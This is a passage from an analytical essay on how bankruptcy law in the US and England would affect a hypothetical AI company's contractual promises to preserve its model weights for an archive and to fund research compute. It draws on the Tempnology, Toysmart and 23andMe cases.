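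The section also helps the licensee get the file. If the archive asks in writing, Pellworth must hand over any copy that the contract entitles the archive to have, and must not interfere with the archive's right to obtain a copy from someone else, such as an escrow agent. These duties apply after rejection. While Pellworth is still deciding, it must either perform the contract or hand over the copy. Section 365(n) extends to agreements "supplementary" to a licence, so the escrow agreement should be described as supplementary in its text.

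The Code's definition leaves out trademarks, which led to a Supreme Court case with wider consequences. Tempnology, a sports clothing maker, licensed Mission Product Holdings to use its trademarks, then filed for Chapter 11 and rejected the agreement. The Bankruptcy Court held that Mission had lost its rights, an appellate panel disagreed, and the First Circuit sided with the Bankruptcy Court, according to Justia's *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* (2019).

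In *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Mission. "A rejection breaches a contract but does not rescind it," Justice Elena Kagan wrote. She gave the example of a dealer who leases a photocopier to a law firm and promises to service it every month. If the dealer stops servicing it, the firm can keep using the machine and sue for its loss. The dealer can't use its own breach as a reason to take the photocopier back, even in bankruptcy.

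The archive could rely on this ruling if section 365(n) does not cover some part of its licence. But Justice Sotomayor wrote in her concurrence in *Mission Product Holdings, Inc. v. Tempnology, LLC* that the Court had not given every trademark licensee an unfettered right to continue. A special contract term or a rule of state law might still end the licence after a breach. The archive's licence should therefore say expressly that no breach by Pellworth ends it.

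In the photocopier example, the law firm keeps the machine but loses the servicing. Similarly, a licensee that keeps its rights under section 365(n) can't get a court to order the bankrupt company to perform the contract, except for a term that makes the licence exclusive. Pellworth wouldn't have to update the archive's code, answer its questions, host the models or provide chips to run them. The archive would also have no right to models that Pellworth trained after the bankruptcy filing.

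A licensee that keeps its rights must still pay the full royalty and can't deduct its losses from it. The archive pays no royalty, but a business customer might pay Pellworth a single fee for a licence and hosting. After rejection, the customer could owe the whole fee for a file it had to run itself. Such customers should have separate prices for the licence and the hosting written into the contract.

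The archive could also go bankrupt. Morgan Lewis explains that courts disagree about whether a bankrupt licensee can keep a licence that it has no right to transfer. The appeals courts covering Delaware and California say that it can't, unless the licensor agrees. Pellworth should therefore agree in advance that the archive can keep the licence in a bankruptcy, and that a named university can take it over.

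### Clauses that bankruptcy sets off

The simplest clause would release the weights on the day Pellworth filed for bankruptcy, but section 365(e) generally makes such a clause unenforceable. A contract can't end or change after a filing solely because of a term about the company's insolvency, financial condition or bankruptcy. Congress wanted companies to have a chance to recover, which would be hard if every important contract ended on the first day. A clause that took effect when Pellworth's net assets fell below $1bn would have the same weakness, because it also depends on financial condition.

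The triggers in the archive's release clause are refused requests, failed storage checks and the end of customer service. Any of these could happen at a solvent company, so a judge is less likely to see them as disguised bankruptcy clauses. A missed escrow deposit would be another good trigger, because it is easy to prove and a company short of money may well miss one months before it files for bankruptcy.

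Even a safe trigger can come too late. Suppose Pellworth stopped serving customers on 1 November 2035. The archive could give its 30 days' notice on 31 December, but if Pellworth filed for bankruptcy on 15 January, the stay would begin before the notice ran out. The archive should then make its written request under section 365(n) and ask the judge to confirm that the escrow agent may release the files. Pellworth might object that the archive's right to use the licence had not yet begun. The archive would reply that Pellworth granted the licence years earlier and that only a condition remained to be met.

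A company in Chapter 11 usually tries to keep its customers, because they make the business easier to sell. The end-of-service trigger might therefore not occur until after a buyer has taken the weights.

### Selling free of other people's interests

Pellworth will probably sell its weights to raise money, and a buyer will want them without old obligations attached. Section 363(f) lets a bankrupt company sell property "free and clear" of someone else's interest if one of five conditions holds, such as that the interest holder consents or that a court could legally make the holder accept money instead. Lenders with security over the weights normally get a claim on the sale price.

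Courts have interpreted "interest" broadly. Trans World Airlines had settled a sex-discrimination case by promising travel vouchers to flight attendants. American Airlines bought most of TWA's assets out of bankruptcy in 2001, and a federal appeals court held in 2003 that American didn't have to honour the vouchers, because the attendants could claim their value in money from TWA's estate. A buyer of Pellworth's business would make the same argument about the council's chip-hours and would probably succeed. The buyer would also try to avoid the requirement in Pellworth's contracts that any new owner sign a deed accepting those contracts.

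The buyer still can't acquire an independent trustee's copy of the weights, and it must run the business lawfully afterwards. The archive's licence should survive too, but only if the archive notices the sale and objects. In *Precision Industries v. Qualitech* (2003), a tenant that knew about a free-and-clear sale and did not object lost its warehouse lease, although another part of the Code protects tenants much as section 365(n) protects licensees.

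The archive should therefore object as soon as it learns of a sale and ask for "adequate protection" under section 363(e). If it has an interest in the weights, the judge must prohibit the sale or attach conditions that protect that interest. The obvious condition is that the buyer takes the weights subject to the licence. The public has no such interest, so it can't use this section. A state attorney general can object on the public's behalf, but would have to rely on another law.

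### Toysmart

Toysmart, an online educational toy retailer majority-owned by a Disney subsidiary, promised in its privacy policy from September 1999 that it would never share customers' information with third parties. The Los Angeles Times' *Toysmart to Destroy Data, Be Paid* reported that the company closed in May 2000 and advertised its customer list in The Wall Street Journal. The list covered about 250,000 customers and included some children's names and birth dates.

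The FTC sued on 10 July, while Toysmart was in bankruptcy, arguing that the sale would make the promise deceptive. The two settled later that month. According to the FTC, the settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only together with its whole website, and only to a company in a related market that agreed to follow the privacy policy. The buyer would need each customer's consent before using the old data in a new way. If the court approved neither a suitable sale nor a reorganisation plan within a year, Toysmart had to destroy the list.

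The commissioners approved these terms three to two. Sheila Anthony, who voted against, wanted customers to have notice and a choice before anyone else received their details. The other dissenter, Orson Swindle, opposed any sale because "'never' really means never". *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* supported the settlement with some reluctance. It argued that Toysmart's failure didn't extinguish its promise, since customers had supplied the data because of that promise.

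Texas objected to the sale under its deceptive trade practices law, and more than 40 other states joined the challenge, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, though counts vary between news reports. On 17 August Judge Carol Kenner declined to set conditions before anyone had bid, as Multichannel Merchant's *Toysmart.com* reported, so the FTC's deal never took effect.

In January 2001 the Disney subsidiary agreed to pay $50,000, or 20 cents per customer, to have the list destroyed. Toysmart disclosed that another company had offered more than $100,000 for the data, according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. Toysmart's creditors, who claimed about $25m, took the lower sum because the FTC and the states were ready to sue over any other sale. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) records that Kenner approved the payment on condition that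 Toysmart's lawyers kept the list and destroyed it once the creditors' claims were satisfied.

No court decided whether the promise bound the bankruptcy estate. Even so, the FTC's conditions became a template for later sales of customer data, according to *The Sale of Personally Identifiable Information in Bankruptcy* (2019).

### 23andMe

Congress added a specific rule for customer data in 2005. Under section 363(b)(1), a bankrupt company whose privacy policy forbids giving personal information to outsiders can sell that information only if the sale is consistent with the policy or the court approves it. The court can approve the sale only after a consumer privacy ombudsman has been appointed, and only if no one has shown that the sale would break another law.

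The bankruptcy of the DNA-testing company 23andMe tested how much protection this provides. The company, which had about 13 million customers, filed in March 2025, partly because of legal claims over a 2023 data breach that affected about seven million people. Since 2007 its main privacy statement had warned that a buyer of the business might acquire customers' data, but said the same privacy terms would still apply. Other parts of its website assured customers that they controlled their genetic information. About 1.9 million customers deleted their accounts after the filing.

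*In re 23andMe Holding Co*, from the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, describes an auction in May that opened at $52m and ended with a winning bid of $256m from the drug company Regeneron. TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had created to buy the business, had bid $146m. TTAM then offered $305m, and Regeneron declined to go higher in a final round in June.

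More than 30 states and the District of Columbia objected. Most settled or stopped opposing the sale, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued. They argued that their genetic-privacy laws required each customer's separate consent. 23andMe had tried to avoid this problem by planning to move the data and the rest of the business into a new subsidiary, then sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM.

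Judge Brian Walsh approved the sale on 27 June. He rejected 23andMe's argument that a permissive privacy policy frees a bankrupt company from state law. But he held that the five states' laws didn't require consent for a transfer to a wholly owned subsidiary that would carry on the same business, and didn't restrict who could own that subsidiary. He also said that 23andMe could have given TTAM the same control through a reorganisation plan, without anyone's consent. That would have cost perhaps $20m more, and customers would have lost the extra protections TTAM was offering. According to Bloomberg Government's *23andMe’s Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025), the sale exposed loopholes in privacy law.

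TTAM had agreed to let customers delete their data and opt out of research permanently, and not to share personal information with insurers. It accepted limits on future mergers and asset sales, promised to obey privacy laws even if its nonprofit status might exempt it, and offered two years of identity-theft monitoring. It also planned to set up a privacy advisory board within 90 days.

The ombudsman, Neil Richards, wanted more. He recommended requiring every customer's consent and forbidding TTAM to use data against customers' best interests. Walsh refused both. He thought a consent requirement might sink the sale or push 23andMe towards the reorganisation plan. On the second proposal, he asked who would decide what the duty required, who could sue and which tribunal would hear disputes, and he said he had no power to create all of that. California asked a federal appeals court to stop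 the sale, but the court refused and the sale closed in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*. (The law firm had advised on the deal.)

### Whether weights would get the same treatment

The FTC used its general power over deception to act against Toysmart five years before Congress passed the privacy rule. That power also covers promises about AI models, so anyone trying to protect Pellworth's weights could point to the case.

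Walsh's ruling on state law may be more useful. He reasoned that a bankrupt company can't sell firearms, human organs or eagles in breach of the laws that restrict everyone else, and that the same applies to customer data. A state could therefore require any seller of model weights to make the buyer honour the seller's published promises to preserve them. The law would have to apply to solvent sellers too, because section 363(l) overrides laws that take property away from a company for being insolvent. Creditors would argue that the law interfered with the bankruptcy court's power to sell property free of other interests.

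Some contractual limits bind a bankruptcy estate as well. Walsh cited *In re Schauer* (1987), in which a bankruptcy trustee couldn't sell a farm cooperative's certificates without the consent that the cooperative's bylaws required. The archive might argue that Pellworth's weights came with similar limits, but a judge would probably treat the restriction on them as an ordinary contract. The cooperative had created the certificates, and its rules defined what their owners had, whereas Pellworth made the weights itself and only later promised to restrict what it did with them.

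The main argument against the comparison is that the Bankruptcy Code protects personal information but has no such rule for promises about weights. Privacy promises also have a stronger moral basis. Customers gave Toysmart personal details because it promised to keep them private, whereas Pellworth's weights exist because the company paid for chips and engineers. Thompson's reasoning would fit better if people had contributed data or unpaid work because Pellworth had promised to preserve the result.

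A company can also keep a promise of secrecy by destroying the data, as Toysmart did in return for $50,000. Pellworth would break its promise by destroying the weights, and keeping it requires someone to guard the files for decades. Pellworth's creditors also have far more at stake, since the weights are worth $6bn, while Toysmart's creditors gave up perhaps $50,000 by refusing the higher offer.

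23andMe's creditors didn't have to give up anything, because the buyer that offered the best privacy terms also offered the most money. So the case doesn't show that a judge would make creditors accept a lower price to protect the public. Judge Walsh also held that only the formal privacy policy in force on the filing date counted under section 363(b)(1), not assurances elsewhere on 23andMe's website. Even if Congress copied that rule for model weights, Pellworth might be able to delete its website promise the day before it filed for bankruptcy.

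A judge would probably approve conditions that a buyer had accepted but would be reluctant to impose expensive ones, so the archive should negotiate with the bidders before the hearing. It could ask the winner to promise to offer the archive a complete copy of any old model before deleting the original, which would cost the buyer little. The sale order could name the archive as the party entitled to enforce that promise, which would answer Walsh's questions about the ombudsman's proposal.

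### How Pellworth's two promises end

Pellworth's contracts produce very different results from the website statement they replaced. Under the statement alone, both promises would probably end with the sale, and neither researchers nor the public would receive anything.

| Stage | Old weights for the archive | Chip-hours for the council |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | The archive asks for its copies under section 365(n) | The council can't sue for missed hours without permission |
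| Rejection | The archive keeps its licence but loses support | The hours stop and the council claims $713m |
| Sale | The buyer takes the weights subject to the licence, if the archive objects in time | The buyer leaves the contract behind |
| Final payment | None needed | About $207m, possibly much less |

The archive can carry on without Pellworth if the escrow deposits were complete. A two-terabyte model would fit on 16 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. At $3 per chip-hour, running it would cost $48 an hour, or $48,000 a year for 1,000 hours of research. The archive would also need to pay for security and for engineers to keep the old code working, but a university or charity could plausibly afford this.

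The council's promised hours cost more than a thousand times as much, and that cost recurs every year. Pellworth rents most of its chips, and in bankruptcy it can reject those rental contracts as well. If it kept some chips and gave the council free time on them, it would be spending its creditors' money.

### Paying for compute after the failure

The council can protect itself only by arranging for someone else to pay. Its safest option is the independent fund described earlier, which would need about $908m to cover thirty years. A reserve of $105m would cover two years, which is long enough for most researchers to finish their projects or find other chips.

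The reserve must not belong to Pellworth. If the council paid Pellworth in advance, the council would be an unsecured creditor for any hours it hadn't received. Prepaying a cloud provider in the council's own name would protect the council from Pellworth's bankruptcy but expose it to the provider's. An independent trustee could hold the money and pay the provider each month. Pellworth should fill the reserve while it is clearly solvent.

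Pellworth could instead ask a bank for a standby letter of credit, under which the bank pays the council if an auditor certifies that Pellworth has missed its hours. The bank pays from its own money, so the stay normally doesn't prevent payment. At an assumed annual fee of 2%, a $105m letter would cost Pellworth $2.1m a year. The bank would probably want security, though, and might refuse to renew the letter once Pellworth looked financially weak. The council should therefore be able to draw the full amount if the bank gives notice that it won't renew.

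An outside operator, such as a university computing centre, could also own the chips from the start. Electricity for 2,000 chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would cost about $2m a year at eight cents per kilowatt-hour. Replacing the chips every five years at $30,000 each would add $12m a year, not counting the building, network and staff. The operator would keep its chips if Pellworth failed, but it would need other donors or a reserve to pay these bills. It could also rent half the chips to businesses and use the profit to support the researchers, who would then get half the promised hours.

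### English administration

In England, Pellworth would probably enter administration, in which an insolvency practitioner takes control from the directors. A moratorium similar to the American stay would prevent the council from suing unless the administrator or the court gave permission. The administrator has no formal power to reject contracts but can usually stop performing them, which would also leave the council with an unsecured claim.

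England has no equivalent of section 365(n), so the archive's rights would depend more on the wording of its licence. If Pellworth later went into liquidation, the liquidator could disclaim an unprofitable contract, and it is uncertain how far this would end a licence the archive was already using. The archive would be safer if it owned a drive with the weights on it before the administration began.

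English courts are more flexible about clauses that take effect on insolvency. In *Belmont Park v. BNY* (2011), the UK Supreme Court upheld a term that changed the order of payment after the bank Lehman Brothers failed, because the parties had agreed it in good faith for commercial reasons. But a term meant to remove assets from creditors is void, and a term transferring Pellworth's weights to the public on insolvency would probably be void for that reason.

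The archive would also have less chance to object to a sale. An administrator can agree a sale before being appointed and complete it within hours of the appointment, usually without a court hearing. A buyer might already own the weights by the time the archive heard about the administration.
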